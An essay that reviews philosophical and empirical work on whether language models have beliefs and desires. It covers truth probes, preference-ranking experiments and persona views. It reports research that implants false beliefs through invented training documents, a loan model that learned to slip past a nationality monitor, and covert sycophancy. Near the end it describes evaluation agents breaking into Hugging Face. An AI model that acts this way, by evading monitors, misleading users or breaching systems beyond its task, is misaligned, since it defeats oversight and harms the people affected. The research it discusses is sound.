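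The prompts also told the models to reason before answering, so a model could write down an estimate and then apply the rule to it. A person might do the same on paper, but we can't tell from the answers whether the estimate existed before the model wrote it down. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, and asked for a probability several times after each. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. In these models, at least, part of the belief seems to form as the model writes.

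### When the answers change

Other researchers have found models that contradict themselves when a question is reframed, act against their stated beliefs, or give probabilities that don't add up. Smolin and Wilder reply that people do these things too. This is a good answer to someone who demands perfect coherence, but enough incoherence should still count against belief, as it does for their weaker models.

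A model's answers can also shift because of what it has just read. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a study in which Geng and colleagues asked models, for example, whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and then had them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models debated or read about the subject, their stated views shifted significantly, and their choices shifted too. This is only weak evidence against belief, because people also change their minds after reading, and we expect their behaviour to change when their beliefs do.

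A model can also be equally confident of two statements but hold one more firmly, a difference that a single degree of belief like z doesn't capture. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well a model's support for a statement persists alongside the other things it believes. Across 12 models, the median stability score was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for what medicines treat. Among statements that a model supported equally strongly on their own, support for the less stable ones changed more under repeated challenge in 83.3% of model-subject combinations.

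It is harder to infer beliefs from what a model says when it may be playing a role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a test that casts the model as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House. The prompt implies that there has been a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, and described its own rigid posture and steady voice as a novelist would. When asked who would be most likely to write prompts like those in the test, it very often suggested an AI safety researcher. Models also nearly always stopped roleplaying when the researchers told them to. So Gemini probably didn't believe it was talking to the President.

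But when the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, they found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. This is plausible, since a model has little evidence about its own identity except its training and its prompt. A changed answer can therefore mean that the model is playing a part or that its belief has changed, and telling it that the game is over is one way to find out which.

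### Baking a cake at 450 degrees

Researchers can also give a model a new belief and see what it affects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, like the claim that a particular golfer had turned down a move to a rival tour. Others were absurd, like the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

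They compared a persuasive prompt, a direct edit to the parts of the network that seemed to store the fact, and further training. The training used 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the claim was true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

They measured how deeply the model believed a claim in three ways. The first was *generality*, or how far the model used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it. For the cake claim, they asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To measure *robustness*, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should use common sense, asked it to find the mistakes in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Third, they measured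 whether the network represented the claim internally the way it represents things it had learned normally.

Direct editing did badly throughout. Prompted models used the claims in their work but often stopped using them under pressure. Models trained on the documents used the claims and usually kept doing so, except for some of the most absurd ones. Giving a model more time to reason made almost no difference. In one case, the model's reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F.

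This is similar to telling two friends different locations for Saturday's party. Training made a lasting change in the model that affected its behavior differently depending on the task. If the model had learned only to repeat a sentence about cakes, we wouldn't expect its estimate of the maintenance budget to change.

Robustness is a less reliable sign of belief than generality. The trained models often tried to persuade their opponent with details from the invented documents. A person who had read thousands of forged textbooks might reasonably do the same. But if no evidence could change the model's answer, the answer would look more like a habit than a belief.

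The trained model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. People can be inconsistent in this way too. A woman who has just moved house may drive to her old address after work, even though she would give the new one if asked. We can say that she knows where she lives and went to the old address out of habit, because nearly everything else she does fits the new one. If the model's behaviour were more evenly split, it might be neither true nor false that it believed the law.

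### Reading a belief from a network

Slocum and colleagues' third measure relied on probes. As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate program used to detect something in these numbers. To build a probe for truth, researchers give the model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", record the activations at one layer, and label each set of activations true or false to match its sentence.

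The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the sentence as true if the total is above a cut-off. Training finds the weights that best sort the labelled examples. If the probe can then sort new sentences from their activations alone, the activations contain information that correlates with whether the sentences are true.

But a network can contain information it never uses. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate this with Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but it learned to make legal moves. Probes of its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

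However, the moves determine the position, so a probe might itself compute the board from a record of the moves. The researchers therefore edited the activations from which the probes decoded a square's colour. The network's next moves changed to suit the altered board, which is strong evidence that it used this information about the board to choose its moves.

A belief must do more than this. Friedman and Duede summarise four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein set for an inner state to count as one:

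1. **Accuracy:** such states are generally true where we would expect the system to know the answer.
2. **Coherence:** they fit together, so the system doesn't represent both a claim and its denial as true.
3. **Uniformity:** they work in the same way across different subjects.
4. **Use:** they help to produce what the system does.

Early probes for truth failed some of these conditions. Levinstein and Herrmann found that a probe trained on affirmative sentences didn't work on negative ones, so it can't have been detecting truth in general. Later probes work better on negative sentences, but some researchers now think that models track truth in two ways, one of which depends on whether the sentence is negative. A probe might also be detecting what experts say or what most people think. These usually agree with the truth in the sentences researchers use for training, so researchers can't tell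 from a high score which of the three the probe has found.

Ordinary truth probes also failed to distinguish deep beliefs from shallow ones. They mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false, whether the researchers had implanted the claims by prompting or by training. Yet the prompted models often abandoned the claims when challenged. The researchers also trained a stricter probe to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, and even when it succeeded, it may have been responding to oddities in the invented documents. Slocum and colleagues accept that a model could represent a claim in an unusual way and still believe it.

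### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede argue that probes can't show that a model has beliefs without much more evidence about its behaviour. Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and merely accepting it. Suppose a host buys beer on the assumption that all twenty guests will come, though she thinks one or two probably won't. She accepts that all twenty are coming without believing it. Her acceptance affects what she buys and fits with her other plans, so it meets many of the conditions for belief.

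We can tell that she doesn't believe it by changing the stakes, since she would refuse an even bet that all twenty would turn up. What a person accepts varies with the practical stakes, whereas what she believes should vary with the evidence. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse to tell acceptance from belief, because researchers haven't designed their examples to separate the two. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, saying that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. Researchers should therefore start with what a model does in many situations, and use that to decide what to look for inside it.

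The best reply is that behavioural evidence has a similar problem, since someone pretending to believe something may act just as a believer would. Smith and colleagues point out that questioning a model may be least reliable when it is keeping up a lie, which is when we most want to know what it believes. Goldstein and Levinstein stress that we can inspect everything inside a language model, which we can't do with a person. So researchers could vary the stakes and read the model's activations at the same time. If a state stopped affecting the answer whenever the stakes were high, it would look more like acceptance than belief.

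Friedman and Duede could agree to this, since they don't reject probes and say only that designing such examples would be a research task in itself. Their argument against current probes is good, but it doesn't show that behaviour must always come first. Researchers learned something by editing Othello-GPT's activations that they couldn't have learned from its legal moves alone.

Smolin and Wilder's results also bear on acceptance, though they weren't testing for it. They varied how bad a missed case was, from two to nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, and one number still predicted the strongest models' choices well. If those models had merely accepted that a patient was ill or healthy, we might expect the number to change with the stakes. But the stakes were only described in a prompt, and the host might also respond differently to a hypothetical bet than to a real one.

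### From representing to believing

In a 2026 paper in *Philosophy of AI*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They split the question into whether models have inner states that represent the world and whether models have stable dispositions to act on those states. They answer yes to the first and leave the second open.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a state represent something, so Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models satisfy each of the main theories. Othello-GPT's activations carry information about the board and affect its moves, as some theories require. Other theories require inner states to share the structure of what they represent. Given a few examples of numerical colour codes for shades of red, GPT-3, a model trained only on text, could work out the codes for shades of blue, which suggests that it had learned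 how colours are related. Theories like Millikan's also require a history of selection, which Goldstein and Levinstein think training provides.

They also consider Grace Helton's argument that you believe something only if you can change your mind when you get strong evidence against it. A finished model's connections no longer change, so it might seem to have no beliefs. They reply that it can still learn from what it reads during a conversation. It will forget this afterwards, but people forget things too.

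Action is a harder case, partly because a model by itself only produces text. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that Google's PaLM-E system can use a robot arm to fetch a bag of potato chips from a counter. They also see no reason why a person who could act only by typing would lack beliefs. Agents that write software break a job into parts, test their work and try again when it fails, so it is natural to say they believe there is a bug and intend to fix it. But users set these agents' goals, and their training and instructions may conflict.

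There is less evidence about intentions. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, its activations represent possible rhymes before it writes the line that will end with one of them. According to Friedman and Duede, Iwan Williams has argued that this falls short of a human intention, because a model that has apparently settled on "hat" may still be influenced by "cat". Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a backup plan in mind. Even so, planning to end a line with a certain word commits a model to very little.

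Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs, because a small change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently. They suggest that each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, which sometimes leads it to say things it doesn't believe. The second suggestion is hard to test without another way to find out what the model believes, because we could explain away any inconsistency as a lie. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that instability is a smaller problem than it seemed, at least for recent models answering questions about probabilities.

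On Dennett's view, those results should be enough to show that the most capable models have beliefs about the patients and players in the experiment, because assuming so predicts their answers well. The weaker models would have vaguer or fewer beliefs. For Jackson and Pettit, having beliefs requires inner states that fill the roles folk psychology describes, so the cake experiment matters more to them. It found a lasting change in the model that affected many different tasks, but didn't show that the change combined with any desires. Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier to settle for theories that require inner representations, because researchers can look for those directly.

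The evidence is less clear by the standard of Ramsey, Stich and Garon, who held that beliefs must be separate states and conceded that finding separate codes in a network would seriously weaken their argument. Othello-GPT's representations of the board's squares come close to being such codes, since researchers can read and change them one at a time. But when Slocum and colleagues edited facts directly, the edits often changed one consequence of a fact and left others as they were. Llama's knowledge of baking cakes may be much less separable than Othello-GPT's representations of the squares.

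## Do AI systems have desires, and whose would they be?

Smolin and Wilder gave their models goals, so their experiment shows little about what a model wants when nobody gives it one. Such desires are harder to identify than a model's beliefs. Smith and colleagues point out that we can usually start from an animal's desires, since nearly all animals want to eat, escape danger and mate. If a hungry dog walks past a bowl of food, we conclude that it hasn't noticed the bowl. A language model has no such obvious drives, so we often know only what it does.

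A model may not want what its training rewarded, such as making few errors in predicting text. Smith and colleagues compare assuming that it does to saying that every animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness. Evolution favoured fitness, but a dog isn't thinking about its genes when it steals food.

Obedience makes it harder to tell whether a system has desires, and whose they are. Suppose a household assistant fetches beer or lemonade, whichever its owner asks for. It may have one standing desire, to do whatever he asks. It may adopt a new desire from him with each request. Or it may want nothing, and respond to requests as a drinks machine responds to buttons. As long as nothing goes wrong, all three descriptions predict the same behaviour.

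Whether an assistant has desires, and which ones, affects what it does when something goes wrong. If the fridge is empty, a drinks machine stops, but an assistant that wants something will look elsewhere, such as on the balcony. If the owner says "never mind" when the assistant is almost at the fridge, an assistant that only wants to obey has no reason to go on, while one that has come to want him to have a beer has some reason to ask if he's sure.

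### One desire and a million beliefs

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) attributes a single desire to chatbots. He uses Dennett's intentional stance because he wants to be as generous to them as possible. In an informal test, he asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married. It answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that Balzac wasn't in Rome on his wedding day, and that a fan called Sally who wanted to see the town where he was married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks you could have predicted these answers only by supposing that ChatGPT believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv, and that millions of other beliefs would be just as useful for predicting what it says. In one trial, however, it said the wedding was in Paris.

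In Dennett's method, we also ascribe the desires a system ought to have, given its needs. People want to inform and warn one another because they depend on cooperation. A chatbot gains nothing by informing anyone, so Frankish sees no reason to say that it wants to. But beliefs alone don't produce action, so he still has to identify some other desire that explains what the chatbot does.

Frankish finds a desire to attribute to chatbots by comparing them with chess computers. A chess computer doesn't play for enjoyment or to pass the time, and the simplest description is that it just wants to play chess. Similarly, he says, a chatbot wants to play the "chat game". The player receives text from an unknown source and has to produce a reply that would be cooperative in a human conversation, which means informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules for a session,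 for example by requiring answers in verse. Frankish concludes that chatbots are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs and almost no desires.

Frankish denies that people are only playing the chat game too, because what they say is connected with much else that they do. A woman who says she wants a beer, for example, also walks to the fridge. This is a good answer for people, but it creates a problem for him with newer systems. An agent that says it will fix a bug, then edits the program and runs the tests, also acts in line with what it says. Frankish would need a larger game to cover such agents, because the only moves in the chat game are text. The more that larger game includes, the less playing it differs from simply wanting to get things done for people.

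Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman address the question in *What does ChatGPT want? An interpretationist guide* (2025). The definition of interpretationism that Smolin and Wilder quote from the paper doesn't mention needs. Under this definition, if "it wants to inform you" predicts a chatbot's behaviour well enough, the chatbot wants to inform you, whether or not it gains anything. Lederman and Mahowald add that the chatbot needn't be conscious either.

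On this approach, we compare rival lists of desires by how well they predict behaviour. "It wants to predict the next word" does badly because, as Frankish points out, we would have to ascribe extremely detailed beliefs about sequences of words to get any prediction from it. "It wants to do whatever users ask" fails when a chatbot refuses to help someone burgle a neighbour. "It wants to be helpful without causing harm" accounts for the refusal, but so does "It wants to play the chat game" if we add one more rule to the game.

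A better test is to let a model choose which question to answer. Someone who wants only to play the chat game has no obvious reason to prefer one question to another, because answering either counts as playing.

### Parrots, kayaks and property rights

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 models which outcome in each pair they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often a model chose each outcome.

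They then tried to explain all of a model's choices by giving each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model favours it. They assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(d) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x 84% of the time. If utilities fitted to some choices also predict others, the choices form something like a single ranking.

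The fit improved as models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, as when a model prefers a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a bicycle, and a bicycle to a parrot. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in under 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

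Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's rankings implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny such a preference if asked directly. An interpretationist then has to decide whether the forced choices or the denial is better evidence of what the model wants. For most purposes, the better evidence is whichever better predicts what the model does when lives are at stake, which the experiment didn't test. Consistent rankings also don't necessarily show desire, since a person can rank 500 paintings consistently without wanting to own any of them.

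### Asking in a different way

Critics say such rankings depend on how researchers put the question. Averaging over both orders of the options can hide this dependence. Suppose a model always picks the parrot when it is option A, but only 40% of the time when it is option B. The average of 70% looks like a moderate preference for parrots, even though the parrot's position made a large difference. Mazeika and colleagues defend averaging as a way to allow for such effects, which also occur in people.

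*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies a stricter test to choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. It checks whether a model's answer changes with the order of the options, their labels, the size of the rewards or the story around them, and counts any sensitivity to format as a sign that surface cues are driving the choice. Tests beyond a standard questionnaire in the same project found that Qwen3 models favoured immediate rewards in extreme and inconsistent ways. This evidence covers one family of models and one kind of preference, so it doesn't show that the rankings of parrots and kayaks are unreliable too.

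In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) varied the content of the options but not their format. If you would rather your village had clean water for a year than a new football pitch, you should also prefer ten years of clean water to the pitch. They turned 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes into ladders of seven versions, from least to most attractive, and compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model should never become less likely to choose an outcome over a given alternative as the outcome moves up its ladder. The table shows how often three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed this test.

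| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning improved every model's results, but the largest model did worse than the middle-sized one. The test is strict, because one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure. A model whose seven scores were all different and in random order would have a 1 in 5,040 chance of passing. A model with coherent but unusual preferences could also fail, since Ajayi and colleagues kept only ladders whose order another model, GPT-5.5, agreed with. Even so, their results show that a model can rank a fixed list with almost no cycles and still choose inconsistently when the items change slightly.

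More recent experiments mostly find that models' rankings are consistent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to the choices of seven models predicted 94.4% of their other choices on average, but the preferences didn't work as incentives. Someone who wants a beer will usually do a little more to get one, so a ranking that has no such effect looks less like a set of desires. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found almost no cycles in choices about investments. The order of a model's preferences was fairly stable, and although their strength varied, this affected the model's choices only when it was nearly indifferent.

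### Making models do what they choose

Most of these experiments end when the model answers, but in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models from ten companies carry out the task they chose. For example, a model might choose whether to convert 20 or 40 numbers into Roman numerals, and then have to convert them. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task, like sorting words alphabetically, than of a creative one, like inventing metaphors. This difference was generally larger in more capable models.

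The models also chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, which Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy. Other things being equal, a model would choose a question without this feature over one with it about 86% of the time, a gap of 310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. Nearly every model's favourites were "leisure" questions, which Wang and colleagues made by telling models to write whatever they liked and then working out questions that would lead to similar text.

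Frankish might say that these models just want to play the chat game well. They did prefer questions where an answer could be very helpful. The same desire could explain their dislike of tedium, because the three tedious tasks, unlike the three creative ones, have right answers. A player who wanted to avoid mistakes would keep the sorting short and not mind writing more metaphors. The leisure questions are harder to explain this way, though a model might choose them out of habit, because they lead to the sort of text it produces most readily.

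Wang and colleagues compare their method with experiments in which people receive what they choose and so have a reason to choose honestly. That reason depends on caring what you get, and whether models care is part of what we want to know. Making the model do the task it chooses still helps, because choosing a task and then doing it is closer to acting on a desire than typing "A" is. Several models also strongly favored options in certain positions, and Wang and colleagues estimated this bias and removed it from the scores.

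They also found fewer cycles in more capable models, as Mazeika and colleagues did. Ajayi and colleagues found no such trend, but they were testing whether preferences extend to new versions of an outcome. On the evidence so far, the best models have fairly stable tendencies to choose some things over others, but we can't yet predict very well how these tendencies will extend to new cases. If desires are dispositions to act, this is modest evidence that the models have desires, and it counts against the view that a chatbot has only one desire.

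### Planning a party

Researchers have to infer a chatbot's desires from its choices, but they can read some language agents' goals in a file. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated village called Smallville. Each agent has a written description of its job, relationships and goals, and a growing record of what it has observed. A language model picks out the important memories, draws general conclusions from them, and writes a plan for the day, which the agent can revise in response to events.

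One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents of the village, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their answers in its plans. Without the goal, it would be hard to say what these conversations had in common. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most theories of desire imply that such an agent has desires.

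| Theory | What it takes to want a party | Does the Smallville agent want one? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | A disposition to do what would bring about a party if one's beliefs were true | Yes |
| Interpretationist | Behaviour that makes sense as the behaviour of a rational agent that wants a party | Yes |
| Hedonic | A disposition to feel pleasure when it seems that there is a party | Only if it can feel pleasure |
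| Representational | An inner state that is about a party and helps cause the right behaviour | Yes, the sentence in its file |
| Commonsense functionalist | A state that fills the folk role of desire | Yes, more or less by design |
| Psychofunctionalist | A state that fills the role that scientific psychology finds for human desires | Perhaps not |

The representational answer is the most surprising, because this kind of theory usually rules out candidates for having desires. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether the brain contains sentences in an inner language. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that these agents certainly have a language of thought, and it is English. Someone could also delete the sentence about the party without changing any other goal. Ramsey, Stich and Garon looked for this kind of separateness between beliefs in their networks and couldn't find it.

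But a written goal may not be a desire. Anscombe's shopper has "butter" on his list, but we say that he wants butter, not that the list does. The list affects what he buys only because he is disposed to follow it. Likewise, the sentence about the party affects the village only because a language model is disposed to write plans that fit it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that the agent is the model and the file together, so the comparison should be with the shopper and his memory. That is reasonable, but then the agent's desire for a party depends on something like the model's standing tendency to comply, as the household assistant's desire did.

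Warren Quinn raised an older worry about the dispositional theory itself. He imagined a man disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and nothing about a radio being on appeals to him. Many people would say he has an urge but doesn't really want the radios on. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action if it arrives at the action by reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals. The Smallville agent would pass this test when it handed out invitations. But we can't use the test to determine whether anything about a party appeals to the agent, because the party is the goal it started from.

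### The network, the conversation or the character

If the agent in Smallville wants a party, that desire belongs to something with its own file, memories and place in the village. It is less clear what would have a chatbot's desires. One trained network may be helping thousands of people at once, including some who want to build a stadium and others who want to stop it. If the network takes on all their goals, it wants the stadium both built and not built. If each conversation has its own desires, the conflicting desires belong to different conversations, and nothing in the system has both.

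In 2023, Murray Shanahan and his colleagues put forward the influential view that a chatbot is always playing a role, so any desires belong to a character. They proposed that until the conversation settles which character, it is best to think of many possible ones at once. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a chatbot needn't have an object in mind from the start, as a person would. If you regenerate its last reply, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. On this view, a chatbot that says it wants to survive wants this only in the sense that a fictional character such as Hamlet wants revenge.

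The view fitted the chatbots of 2023 better than it fits today's, which keep to one character much more consistently. Ajayi and colleagues cite recent evidence that a model's personas correspond to stable states inside the network and affect many parts of its behaviour, so they are more than surface behaviour. Even playing a role can have real effects, since an agent playing a thief could take your money if it had access to your bank account.

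*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes David Chalmers on people who say that a new being, "Aura", has emerged from their chats with beliefs and projects of its own. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers favours the view that a user is talking to something tied to the conversation, rather than to the network itself or any particular machine. A company may process one message on one server and the next on another, but the conversation's text carries over. *tools agents and sycophantic things*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also treats each conversation as a separate subject for the intentional stance, without claiming that it has a mind. Frankish assumes that the agent is a physical copy of the model running on a server, but allows that there may be a case for counting each chat separately.

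In *Where is the mind?* (2026), Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin discuss persona vectors, which are patterns in a network's activations that accompany character traits, such as a tendency to flatter. These vectors suggest another candidate for what would have any desires, which Smolin and Wilder describe as the model while it inhabits a particular persona. This candidate differs from both the network and the conversation, because a persona can appear in millions of conversations and one conversation can shift between personas.

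Smolin and Wilder's study of beliefs found that a model's answers were easier to predict from other answers given after the same piece of reasoning than from answers given after a different piece, though the latter usually helped too. Something similar may be true of desires. An interest in finishing this user's essay by Friday belongs most naturally to one conversation, while a dislike of harmful tasks does not. Daily Nous (2025) quotes Anthropic's report that Claude avoided activities that could contribute to harm in several kinds of experiment.

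The ranking experiments can't have measured the desires of a single conversation, because Mazeika and colleagues sampled each choice independently and Ajayi and colleagues made about 420,000 separate requests. If the resulting rankings belong to anything, it must be something those exchanges share, such as the network or its usual character. Someone who thinks each conversation has its own desires should therefore treat a ranking as something like an opinion poll result, which can be consistent even if some respondents disagree with it.

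### What were the agents after?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that studies what AI systems can do, investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. In August it judged that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers.

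This is a belief-desire explanation, and it raises Davidson's question of which of two reasons someone acted on. Either motive would lead an agent to look for files about the test. One motive could also serve the other, since an agent might study a scoring system in order to score well, and might steal the answers for the same reason.

The agents' choices would help to separate the motives. An agent that wants the answers should copy them when it finds them, use them, and stop looking. One that wants to understand the scoring should pass over a list of answers and read the program that awards the points. Researchers could also run copies of the agents in a closed simulation and give them a full account of the scoring. If the copies then lost interest in breaking in, this would support METR's view. If they lost interest only when they had the answers, it would count against it.

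The agents' written reasoning is evidence too. Smith and colleagues thought in 2025 that models of the time had difficulty carrying out complicated deceptive plans without putting them into words, though they warned that this might not last. The hundreds of agents involved also may not have shared a single motive. Some could have been after the answers while most were not.

Christopher Summerfield and his colleagues think that researchers are often too quick to explain a model's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They say that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. A chimpanzee named Nim,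 for example, seemed to sign in sentences, but the psychologist Herbert Terrace concluded from recordings that Nim was mostly copying what his teachers had just signed.

Something similar can happen with models. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to assess loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. It learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It may have been planning to fool the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording that training happened to reward. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the task was so narrow.

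But they also defend using words like "wants" and "believes". Deceiving someone involves trying to give them a false belief, so nobody can say what scheming is without mentioning beliefs and goals. Researchers need tests that can tell a goal from a habit. Smith and colleagues suggest one for a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. If it changes its behaviour to suit what the owner seems to believe, it may be trying to mislead him.

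Summerfield and his colleagues could accept this, because they object to ascriptions that nobody has tested properly, and METR's judgement can be tested. It also matters in practice. If METR is right, telling the agents how the test was scored might have removed their main reason for breaking in, while locking the answers away more securely would not have.
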